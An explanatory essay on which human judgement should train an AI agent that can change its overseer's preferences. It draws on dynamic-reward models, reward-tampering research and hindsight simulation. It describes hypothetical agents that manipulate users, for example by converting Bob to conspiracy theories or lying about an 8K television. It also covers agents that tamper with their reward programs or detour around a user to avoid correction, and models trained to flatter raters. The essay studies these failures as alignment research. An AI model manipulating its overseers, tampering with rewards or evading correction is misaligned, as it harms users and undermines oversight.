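# Whose judgement should count when an AI agent can change its overseer's mind

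## Why the choice of judge matters when the judge can change

Developers often train artificial intelligence (AI) systems using human approval. People rate a system's outputs, compare pairs of them, or just click on some and ignore others, and training makes the approved kind of behaviour more common. This works best if those people have settled preferences that the system can learn and serve. But preferences change, and a system that talks with someone every day, or chooses what they read, can be one of the causes. This raises a question for AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want. If an action changes what a person believes or wants, should we judge it by what they wanted beforehand, by what they want afterwards, or by something else?

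Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a woman called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. So far this is an ordinary change of mind, and the assistant has to side with either the earlier Alice or the later one.

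Now suppose the developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than repeatedly urging her to eat well. It therefore drops her original request and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied and endorses the change in herself, so she would not complain if asked. But when she made her original request, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

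The *overseer* is the person or group whose approval trains or steers an agent, a system that chooses actions. Alice is her assistant's overseer, and a chatbot's user is an overseer if the company trains on that user's ratings. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action and its result, and in training on approval this number stands in for the overseer's evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot's policy until it scores well with that second model. The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps that training takes into account. With a horizon of one, only an action's immediate reward counts. With a longer horizon, a policy can score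 well by accepting a lower reward now for a larger gain later, and changing the overseer's mind can be a way to do this.

### From one reward function to many

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and one reward function. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon. Since the model has only one reward function, it has a single judge that never changes.

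Carroll and colleagues drop this last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (the dynamic-reward model, for short) has five parts:

- S, the states of the outside world: what is on the screen, what is in Alice's kitchen.
- Θ (theta), the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
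- A, the actions open to the agent.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition function. Given the present world s, the present person θ and an action a, it supplies the probability that the world will next be s′ and the person will next be θ′.
- Rθ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

The transition function models the agent's power over its judge, since an action can change the person as well as the world. The problem comes from the family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. The same event can have as many scores as there are cognitive states, because each reward function also scores events that happen while the person is in another state. For example, someone sober can have firm views on what a friend should let them do when drunk.

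Carroll and colleagues define the reward function Rθ as whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would produce if someone applied it to the person in state θ. Applying it to the same person twice, eighty years apart, would almost certainly give different results.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total score when Rθ scores every step from t = 0 to t = H − 1, where H is the horizon. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if some policy has a chance of bringing the person into that state. Disagreement about the scores is not enough to produce ambiguity, because two versions of Alice could score a plan very differently and still rank the same plan first, in which case nobody would have to choose between the two versions.

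### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, which is small enough to work by hand, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it exposes him, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he keeps or returns to his natural outlook. The outside world has a single state, so only Bob's mind can change.

Under Bob's original view, each showing of a conspiracy theory scores −100 and each step of doing nothing scores +10. Under his converted view, a showing scores +100 and doing nothing scores −100. The scores for doing nothing come from an example about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. Bob starts unconverted, and the interaction lasts five steps.

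| Who judges | Show conspiracies at all five steps | Do nothing at all five steps | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 5 × 10 = +50 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | 5 × 10 = +50 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 | 5 × 10 = +50 | Show conspiracies |

In the first row, the unconverted Bob scores everything. In the second row, the first showing reaches an unconverted Bob, who hates it, and the other four reach a converted Bob, who loves them. In the third row, a converted Bob looks back and gives +100 even to the showing that converted him. Mixing the two actions over the five steps does not beat the better column under any judge. So the best policy depends on the judge, even when the events being judged are the same.

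The horizon matters for the second judge in particular. Over one step, showing conspiracies earns −100, against +10 for doing nothing. Over two steps it earns 0 against 20, and over three steps 100 against 30. Conversion therefore scores higher over three or more steps, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. The judge at the end favours conversion even over one step, by +100 to +10, because a single showing is enough to make the man approve of it.

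Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, the second row's conclusion that Bob's four very good moments outweigh his one bad one depends on two contested assumptions. The first is that a person's good is a sum over moments. The second is that scores from different selves are on the same scale, so that the believer's +100 cancels the sceptic's −100. The third row also depends on the second assumption, since it sets 500 points from a believer against 50 from a sceptic. One might try to repair the example by letting the unconverted Bob's disapproval grow with the horizon, so that converting him is never worthwhile. But then the converted Bob should have the same right to adjust his scores, and the two would go on raising them in response to each other without end.

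The ambiguity arises without any such comparison. The original Bob gives +50 to doing nothing and −500 to conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −500 to doing nothing and +500 to conspiracy theories. If each view is taken separately and kept fixed for all five steps, each Bob ranks the policies on his own scale, and no policy is best for both. The ambiguity would disappear if the converted Bob rated conspiracy theories as low as the original does, and doing nothing at least as high, because both would then want the system to do nothing.

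Developers already pick one of these judges when they pick a training method, even if they haven't thought about it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning generally count clicks as they come in, which is close to judging by Bob at each moment. Standard RLHF asks people to compare answers after reading them, so an answer can get a higher rating by changing the rater's mind. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging by Bob at the end. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then optimises long conversations to fit that record is relying on Bob at the start. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are rough and hold only under simplifying assumptions. They compare eight rules for choosing the judge and find a weakness in every one.

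### Can the mathematics pick the judge?

Most readers probably side with the original Bob and feel that the converted Bob has lost his standing to judge. That makes the matching example of Diana uncomfortable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them even for the times when she will be tired and won't want them. Her example has the same states, actions, transitions and scores as Bob's, yet many people will feel that her later self, which the system brought about, has the better claim to judge.

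If both intuitions are right, no rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. Any single rule its designers give it will go wrong in one of them. Carroll and colleagues do not insist that the energised Diana is right. Diana might have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, and nudging her against her wishes risks paternalism.

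An obvious objection is that the model must be incomplete, because whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's ought to be in the description. Carroll and colleagues partly concede this, but they reply that getting everything of moral relevance out of people and into reward numbers will be very hard, so in practice structurally identical cases with opposite answers will keep turning up. The strength of the example depends on that prediction. The designer of one narrow product could often avoid the difficulty by writing a rule for the case at hand, as they acknowledge. The difficulty is more serious for general assistants and social media feeds, where one rule has to cover many kinds of influence.

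Two apparent shortcuts still leave someone to choose which Bob's judgement counts. The first treats Bob's cognitive state as part of the world and writes a single reward function that depends on it. Someone still has to decide which Bob scores a given step. The most natural reading is that the Bob of that moment does, which is the same as the second row of the table. The second shortcut uses an ordinary decision process with the history packed into its state. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a process can exactly reproduce any way of scoring whole histories, but someone has to choose the way of scoring first.

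The other shortcut is to look for one true reward function behind the person's changing ones. There seem to be two ways to find it. Researchers could infer it from people's inconsistent and biased feedback, but that would take an accurate model of human bias, and earlier work has shown that learning such biases is impossible in general. Or they could ask the person under ideal conditions for judging, when fully informed and calm. But philosophers who have described such an ideal observer set requirements that no real person could meet (omniscience, on one account). Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true function exists. Even if it does, designers will have only imperfect estimates of it that appear to change over time, and they will still have to choose which one to use.

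### Influence compared with what?

Bob would have kept changing without the system, because he also reads other things and has friends. So to say that an agent influenced him, we have to say how he would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. Under that policy, the model gives a probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person would pass through. This distribution is the no-agent baseline, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

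In the worked example's baseline, Bob is never converted. Using Bob's judgement at each moment gives the agent an incentive to influence him when the example runs for five steps, but not when it runs for two. Using his judgement at the start creates no such incentive at either length, because he starts unconverted.

This definition is deliberately broad. A mathematics lesson, a good therapist's exercise and a swindle all count as influence if they send the person down a different path. Manipulation is the narrower category of influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness, though people dispute exactly where it begins. The definition of influence also doesn't require intention. An agent whose only goal was to behave as randomly as possible could still accidentally shift someone's preferences in a regular direction, and Carroll and colleagues would say that its objective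 creates an incentive to influence. Many earlier definitions leave out such side effects. Including them seems reasonable from the point of view of the person whose mind has changed, since unintended influence can change them just as much.

The baseline is the weak point. Doing nothing is well defined in Bob's case, but a news feed has to show something. In another of their examples, about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site ranking by upvotes would serve it, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead compares the agent's policy with a reference policy, which need not be inaction, and notes that cultural and developmental context affects which reference is suitable. It also replaces the yes-or-no definition with a measure of how far, at each step, the preferences expected under the agent's policy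 are from those expected under the reference. It limits both the total over the whole horizon and the shift in any single step, so an agent could meet the limits while changing someone a little at a time, but not all at once. Somebody still has to choose the reference and the size of the limits.

People also have preferences about being influenced at all. The dynamic-reward model can capture these only indirectly, because its reward functions score actions and their effects on the outside world, not the change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make the decision themselves, and others worried about bias. A system could satisfy every preference such a person later holds and still have influenced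 them in a way they objected to from the start.

### What changes between before and after

So far, "Bob before" and "Bob after" have each referred to Bob's whole state of mind at one moment. At least three things can change between those moments, and it matters which of them did.

The overseer may come to know more of the facts, or fewer. Suppose Alice gets a test result showing that her condition is milder than she feared. She now wants different food, although she still cares about the same things. The overseer's values may also change. Alice may still believe that fast food is bad for her but now care less about her health than about the pleasure of eating. Or the overseer may have seen the consequences of a choice. After six months of fast food, Alice knows how it feels, which she could only guess when she made her first request. These consequences are facts too, but nobody could have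 told her them in advance, and she never finds out how six months of a different diet would have gone.

If Alice simply knows more than she did, it is hard to see why her earlier judgement should override her later one. If the assistant falsely reassured her, she knows less than she did before, and her later judgement deserves little weight. The contested cases are mostly those in which her values have changed and nobody lied to her.

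In practice the three are difficult to separate. Carroll and colleagues chose the term "cognitive state" over "preferences" because existing techniques for learning rewards don't distinguish the three from one another or from moods, appetites and mistakes. These techniques may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have, and they are inclined to say the same about someone who refuses breakfast because they have just eaten. One remedy they mention is to score each event as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that an agent gains nothing by deceiving them. Somebody must then decide which beliefs are correct. This matters in Bob's case because becoming a conspiracy theorist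 is largely a change in what he believes is true, but the model treats it as a new set of values for everything the system does.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same difficulty in data on people whose moral judgements shift over time. Some shifts are legitimate, for instance when a person's later decisions reflect preferences they have had time to form well, and an AI system should follow them. It may be right to ignore others. Technical remedies exist, such as discounting certain preferences, but applying them properly requires knowing why the person's judgement changed. A record of ratings before and after does not by itself contain that information.

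### Five positions

Researchers have taken five broad positions on who or what should judge an agent's actions. Some would judge an action by the preferences the overseer had before it. Others would use the overseer's verdict after seeing the results. A third group would use the preferences the overseer would have developed if the agent had not acted. A fourth would remove the agent's incentive to change its judge, either by scoring each action on its own, so that later approval earns nothing, or by leaving the agent's effect on the judge out of what it maximises. A fifth would judge the influence itself, by whether the agent changed the overseer's mind in a legitimate way.

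## Judging by the preferences held before the action

Suppose the developers of Alice's assistant had recorded what she wanted on the day she asked it for help with her health, and had scored everything it did afterwards against that record. Soothing her worries until she was happy to live on fast food would not raise the assistant's score, because her increased satisfaction would not count. Her later approval would not count either, so a change she came to endorse would score no better than one she resented.

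The argument for this position is that an agent can't change what a person wanted before it acted, but it may have influenced anyone who judges the action afterwards. Surgeons ask for consent before they operate for a similar reason. A patient's later gratitude may be sincere, but it doesn't replace consent. Under this rule, the agent should leave Bob alone if he starts out unconverted, which is the answer most people want.

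Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial-reward objective*. The agent should follow the policy π with the largest value of

E_π [ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The subscript θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows π. Scoring uses only θ₀, even though the person's actual state, θₜ, may change from step to step. An agent that plans well will still predict those changes, because they affect what happens next in the world.

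### When the objective is a program that can change

A similar problem arises when the judge is a piece of software. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer. The user can correct this program, and the agent may be able to alter it. Write Θₜ for the reward function in force at time t, Sₜ for the state of the world, and m for the last step. At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the actions that maximise

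R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Whichever reward function is in force at a future moment scores that moment, so the agent can raise its total by changing the function. *Current-reward-function optimization* replaces this sum with

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

At time k, the agent scores every future state with the current reward function, Θₖ. It can't tamper with Θₖ, because Θₖ was in place before the agent chose its action. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

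At the next step, though, the agent will plan with Θₖ₊₁, which may be different. It might spend several steps pushing rocks to a goal and then, after the reward function changes, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency, and agents can handle it in two ways.

A *TI-considering* agent (TI for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will serve a different function. Those actions may score badly by the present function, so the agent's best plan may be to prevent the change. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their objectives for this reason. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if the present function will guide all its later actions, even though it may not. A future change of function therefore doesn't affect the score it predicts, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong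 used the same approach in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

### Rocks and diamonds

The difference shows up clearly in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The program mistakenly starts with the values reversed, with Θ_rock at +1 and Θ_diamond at −1. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both values. If it steps on the square belonging to one of the values, that value flips between −1 and +1. The user stands next to the agent's starting square, on the direct path to the rocks and diamonds, so the agent has to take a detour to avoid the correction.

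| Agent | Route | Final values | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond value, avoids the user | Rock +1, diamond +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and both value squares | Rock +1, diamond −1 | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Walks straight over the user | Rock −1, diamond +1 | Diamonds |

With one rock and one diamond, the starting values give 1 a step for the rock in the goal area, and adding the diamond brings that down to 0. After the standard agent has flipped the diamond value, the two together earn 2, so it gains by tampering. If the TI-considering agent walks over the user, its later self will deliver the diamond, which the current reward function scores at −1 a step, so a detour around the user is worthwhile. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver the rock whichever way it walks, so a detour would only take longer. It sets out to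 fetch rocks, meets the user, and ends up fetching diamonds.

"Judge by the earlier preferences" can describe two very different agents. The TI-considering agent defends the earliest record, including the mistake in it, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts each new record as it comes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Developers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best possible next action, may be TI-ignoring by nature. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the next action the agent actually takes, may be TI-considering.

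The grid world is an easy test because it has a right answer. The user wanted diamonds all along, and only the program was wrong. When the overseer's own mind changes, there may be no fixed intention for the change to move towards.

The result is also hard to apply to people for a more technical reason. Everitt and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. The function must score only states of the world, regardless of which reward function is in force. It must also be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. (The result for TI-considering agents also requires that the function carry no information about how the world will develop.) A program hidden inside a robot could be private, but Alice's preferences are not, because they affect what she buys, what she eats and whether she goes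 along with the assistant's suggestions. An agent that serves Alice's earlier preferences might therefore do better by changing her present ones, if she would then behave in ways that her earlier preferences would score highly.

### When satisfying the earlier wish means changing the person

Carroll and colleagues give an example of such a change, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he takes up the life of a poet, he will find he is averse to it.

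The initial-reward objective scores every step by the preferences of the ambitious Derek, who rates a poet's life highly. The best policy is therefore to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts. But the Derek who lives that life rates it at −10 a step. After twenty steps his total is −200, while the assistant's has risen the whole time. Replacing −10 with −1,000 wouldn't change the assistant's policy, because the unhappy poet's ratings don't count toward its score. So the initial-reward objective can do arbitrarily badly by the standard of what the person wants at each moment.

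The assistant gets no reward for making Derek dislike poetry. The dislike is a by-product of the life he wanted. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive to influence him, because their definition includes side effects.

In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and his original score rises from −1 to 0. By his new preferences, the same two units score −5, because he now worries about dehydration and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the story is implausible, but it shows that when preferences are not private, an assistant can satisfy an old preference by replacing it with a new one.

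Someone who favours the earlier judge can defend the policy in Derek's case. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so he had already accepted the misery that followed. People do make commitments like this, and they might be angry with a helper who gave up on them after one bad month. But this defence covers only what the earlier Derek foresaw, and the policy also ignores anything he later discovers about a poet's life that he couldn't have known in advance.

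The defence is weaker for Charlie, who wanted more water and never agreed to be frightened. Developers can partly fix this because a reward function can score the agent's actions as well as their results. If Charlie objects to scare tactics beforehand, they can put his objection in the record. But they would have to ask him, and he would have to anticipate the tactic.

### Lock-in

The rule worked in Bob's example because he started out unconverted. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy by that record is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, even though he would have returned to his natural outlook if left alone. Carroll and colleagues add that a chance event might return him to that outlook partway through. He would then want no conspiracy theories, but the optimal policy would be to convert him again.

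This is *lock-in*, in which the agent keeps a person's preferences as they were at one moment, even against changes the person would welcome. Writers on advanced AI have mostly used the term for the values of whole societies, but Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person interacting with a system over time.

Lock-in can also happen when nobody holds false or harmful beliefs. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a robot and a person make onion soup together. The person's taste in jobs is a number between 0, where they enjoy only delivering finished plates, and 1, where they enjoy only putting onions in pots. The person grows to like the job they do, so each onion they deliver moves the number halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0. The person also wants the team to score well.

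Suppose this person starts at 0 and wanders into a corner of the kitchen where there are spare onions. They could carry one back to a pot with almost no effort, and it would help the team's score. But it would also move their taste to 0.5, and from then on they would want to spend more time on onions, which the original record doesn't reward. So the robot blocks their way to the pot, which prevents the experience that would have taught them to enjoy something new.

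The most realistic of these cases is a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn a personal reward model from a client's current preferences, then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to score well on that model in the long run. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn the model, Carroll and colleagues expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if the client was bound to question them later. This could happen even if the model captured the client's preferences perfectly, because people often go to therapy to change, and a model of their present preferences gives that change a low score.

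The same thing could happen to many people at once. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which every user has a personal assistant. They represent a user's values as a point in space, V. The assistant keeps a running estimate of those values, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would suit the user's present circumstances best, and it moves as circumstances change. At every step, V moves part of the way towards E as the user learns, and part of the way towards M under the assistant's influence. Then M moves part of the way towards V. (The full model also includes other people's influence and some random exploration.)

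If E moves at a steady speed v, their equations put the user's values behind it by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and w is how quickly the user learns. With no assistant (α = 0) the lag is v/w. With their default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40v with the assistant and 20v without it, so the assistant doubles it.

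They also simulated a sudden change in circumstances. Users whose assistants had a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Users whose assistants had a strong pull (α = 0.5) got stuck with outdated values and kept using the assistant heavily. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its estimate drifts from their own values, but these users' values and the assistant's estimate stayed close together while both were out of date. The researchers call this the trust trap.

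No real users took part, and the model assumes that assistants have a pull towards past values. The results therefore show how lock-in would behave under that assumption, but not how strong the pull is in practice. The model also assumes that every set of circumstances has a best set of values. That makes it easy to say when someone's values are out of date, but in Bob's case people disagree about whether his are.

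### Refreshing the record

An obvious repair is to ask people again from time to time. Carroll and colleagues consider the extreme version, in which the agent makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the person's preferences at that step. This is essentially the TI-ignoring agent from the grid world, with a person's changing preferences in place of the program. In several of their examples it behaves differently from an agent with a single fixed record:

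| Person at the start | One record, taken at the start | New record at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, unconverted | Never show conspiracy theories | Show none while he remains unconverted |
| Bob, converted | Always show them, even if he returns to his old outlook | Show them while he remains converted |
| Derek, ambitious | Push him into poetry and keep him there | Push him while he is ambitious, stop once he is unhappy |
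| A news reader who still trusts the site | Always show clickbait | Show clickbait until the reader is disillusioned, then ordinary news |

Refreshing the record helps Derek, because the assistant stops once he hates being a poet, though it would start again if giving up poetry revived his ambition. It also helps the news reader, but only after the clickbait has made the reader stop trusting the site.

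Asking again does much less for the converted Bob. When the developers come back to ask what he wants, the agent has just kept him from changing. A single step of doing nothing would have returned him to his natural outlook, but the agent's best policy never includes that step. He asks for more conspiracy theories, and the new record of his preferences matches the old one. This is why Carroll and colleagues think that periodic retraining wouldn't necessarily undo lock-in. Retraining more often helps only if something other than the agent changes Bob's mind and the developers reach him before the agent does.

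Frequent refreshing keeps the record of a person's preferences from going out of date, but it also weakens the original argument for the position, which was that the agent had not yet had a chance to influence those preferences. If someone uses an assistant every day, the preferences they hold before today's conversation may already have been influenced by yesterday's.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes this loop at the scale of a population. Language models learn what people believe from data, reinforce those beliefs in their answers, and then learn from the same people again. Each round of retraining could therefore entrench beliefs instead of correcting them. The paper reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. This is only suggestive evidence for the hypothesis, because other things can change when a company releases a new model.

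Refreshing the assistant's estimate does help when something outside the agent is changing people's values. In the formula from Tomašev and colleagues, raising the update rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40v to 24v. Even at λ = 1 the lag is 22v, compared with 20v without an assistant. They also tried weakening the assistant's pull while the user was adapting, which worked properly only if the assistant also updated its estimate faster. Otherwise the estimate stayed near the old values and drew the user back towards them once the pull returned. In their equations, both adjustments depend on how far the user's values are from the best ones, so a real assistant would need to know what those are.

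Refreshing also requires the system to notice that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this by generating long conversation histories for users whose preferences change after life events, then asking a model to pick the response that suits the user now. One of the four wrong options suits the user's old preference. Evenly spread mistakes would land on that option 25% of the time, so a higher share suggests that the model is following an outdated record. Because a life event causes each change, the current preference is always the correct one to follow, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model should follow a preference that the model itself brought about.

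### Short tasks and the right to cancel

The rule has fewer problems with short tasks. When someone asks an agent to book a train ticket, what they want at the start will almost always match what they want ten minutes later, so it hardly matters which one developers use. But people also want help with their health, education and state of mind, where the work takes months and a good result may involve a change in the person. A long series of short tasks can have the same effect. A short horizon also doesn't remove every incentive to influence someone. In Derek's example, pushing him into poetry is the best policy for his ambitious self even when the agent plans only one step ahead.

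Another repair is to let the overseer cancel the record at any time. This only works if the agent doesn't resist, so it calls for the TI-ignoring design. But an agent with that design doesn't prepare for cancellation. It might sign Alice up for two years at a gym, assuming she will want to go the whole time. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents uncertain about future updates can plan for several possible reward functions, and may therefore take more care over side effects.

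Cancelling also depends on the person noticing that something is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues added a parameter to their model for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. In the model, sycophancy hides part of the gap between the assistant's estimate of the user's values and the user's real values. People can still cancel, but as sycophancy approaches its maximum they see no reason to, and they keep using the assistant almost all the time, however outdated its estimate has become.

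A harder question is who has the right to cancel. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) defines a related kind of lock-in, in which an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's authorization. The paper contrasts this with sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user expresses now. By this definition, an assistant that refused Alice fast food only because she had always eaten salads would be locking her in. But Alice authorized the refusal when she first asked for help, and now she has changed her mind. The definition doesn't settle whether an authorization still counts after the person has withdrawn it.

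If Alice can always withdraw her earlier preferences, the developers have given up judging by them in exactly the cases where they conflict with her later ones. Bob, once converted, could also cancel his original objection to conspiracy theories. If Alice can never withdraw her earlier preferences, she is bound by them. As a compromise, she could decide at the start how she may change her mind, for instance by asking twice, a week apart. This would protect her from a passing craving, and probably from one persuasive conversation with her assistant, but not from an assistant that spent the whole week reassuring her.

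## Judging by the overseer's later verdict

The opposite view is that Alice should have the last word once she has lived with the results. When she asked her assistant to refuse her fast food, she was guessing what a strict diet would be like, but six months later she knows. If the assistant still follows her first request, it gives her guess more weight than her experience.

People learn what they want partly by getting it, and an overseer who judges only in advance can't use what they learn. Derek wanted to be a poet but hated it once he became one, and he probably couldn't have discovered this by thinking harder beforehand. Diana didn't want nudges while she was on the couch but was glad of them once she was energised. According to Carroll and colleagues, the intuition behind relying on the later verdict is that the best evaluation is retrospective, because people generally refine their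 wants and judgements over time.

That is only a general tendency. *Moral Change or Noise?* allows for ignoring a later change if the person had stopped weighing all the information in front of them. A later verdict given in a hurry has no special authority.

### The final-reward objective

Carroll and colleagues write this position as an objective that differs from the initial-reward objective by one subscript. The agent should follow the policy π with the largest value of

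E_π [ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Rθ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the agent's last action. The person in that state scores every step, including those taken before they reached it. Unlike the starting state θ₀, θ_H depends on what the agent does, so the agent influences how its actions are judged as well as choosing them. The best policy is the one whose actions score highest when judged from the final state they produce.

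Carroll and colleagues object that judging by the later verdict gives the agent carte blanche. In Bob's example, this standard makes converting him the best policy even over a single step, scoring +100 against +10. Judging at each moment would at least count his first objection against the system. The final verdict leaves it out because Bob has changed his mind by then, so converting him would still be the best policy if his objection were −1,000,000 instead of −100.

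Carroll and colleagues conclude that this objective is the most susceptible to incentives to influence of the eight they compare. Its one attraction in this example is that the trainer would nudge Diana off the couch, as many people think it should, because her numbers are the same as Bob's.

### Ordinary ratings as a late verdict

RLHF comes close to this objective even though nobody chose it. In the original 2017 version, people watched clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. Carroll and colleagues think a viewer whose opinion changed while watching would plausibly judge the whole clip by their final opinion. Training on those choices then rewards whatever leaves viewers with a favourable final opinion.

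The match is looser for chatbots. Carroll and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one step, so the answer can shift the reader's view along the way. The reader then scores the whole answer in the state of mind that reading it has produced, so when someone compares two answers, each in effect has its own judge. This interpretation assumes that the reader's mind returns to the same starting point before each answer, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it is something of a stretch. If the whole answer counts as a single step, the same training looks more like scoring one action at a time. A closer match would be a chatbot trained on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give to a whole conversation when it ends.

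Often a third party, rather than the user, reads a conversation and rates it. The agent then has an incentive to influence that rater. Carroll and colleagues expect that, unless developers take special measures, training may push a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Experiments have since tested whether models learn to exploit users' ratings in this way.

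People give these ratings at the end of a conversation, after reading the answer but before seeing what happens to someone who acts on it. The case for a later verdict depended on people having lived with the results, so it doesn't apply to these ratings.

### Rating the outcome instead of the forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to supply the missing experience. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their model, a user talks to an AI system until time k and then acts on the conversation, for instance by buying something. The user's real benefit is

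U = Σ_{t=k}^{k+N} γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the user's own action, N is the number of later steps that count, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant steps less weight. Here θ stands for the user's underlying preferences only, and it stays the same throughout. A separate variable, z, holds the user's internal state when the conversation ends, including what they now believe about the world.

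Write EU(s, z; θ) for the benefit that the user can expect if the world is really in state s and they leave the conversation in state z. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of averaging it:

- The *foresight value* averages EU(s, z; θ) over the states of the world that the user thinks likely, given z.
- The *hindsight value* averages EU(s, z; θ) over the states that a separate world model thinks likely.

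The user's beliefs affect both values because they determine what the user does next. In the foresight value, they also determine how well the user expects that to turn out, which is what an immediate rating measures. An AI system can therefore raise the foresight value by making the user more hopeful, even if the product hasn't changed.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the sets on sale has it. Buying a set that meets the requirement is worth +1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A chatbot convinces the shopper that one set is 90% likely to have 8K, while the world model puts the chance at 10%. The conversation's foresight value, based on the shopper's belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its hindsight value, based on the world model's estimate, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With an honest chatbot, the shopper buys nothing and both values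 are 0. Training on foresight value therefore favours the false claim over honesty, while training on hindsight value does the reverse.

This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. If the world model were given the conversation and treated the chatbot's claims as true, it would simulate a delighted owner watching films in 8K, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong about televisions, but its mistakes will be the same whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them. They therefore argue that the method works even when the chatbot's own underlying model does the simulating.

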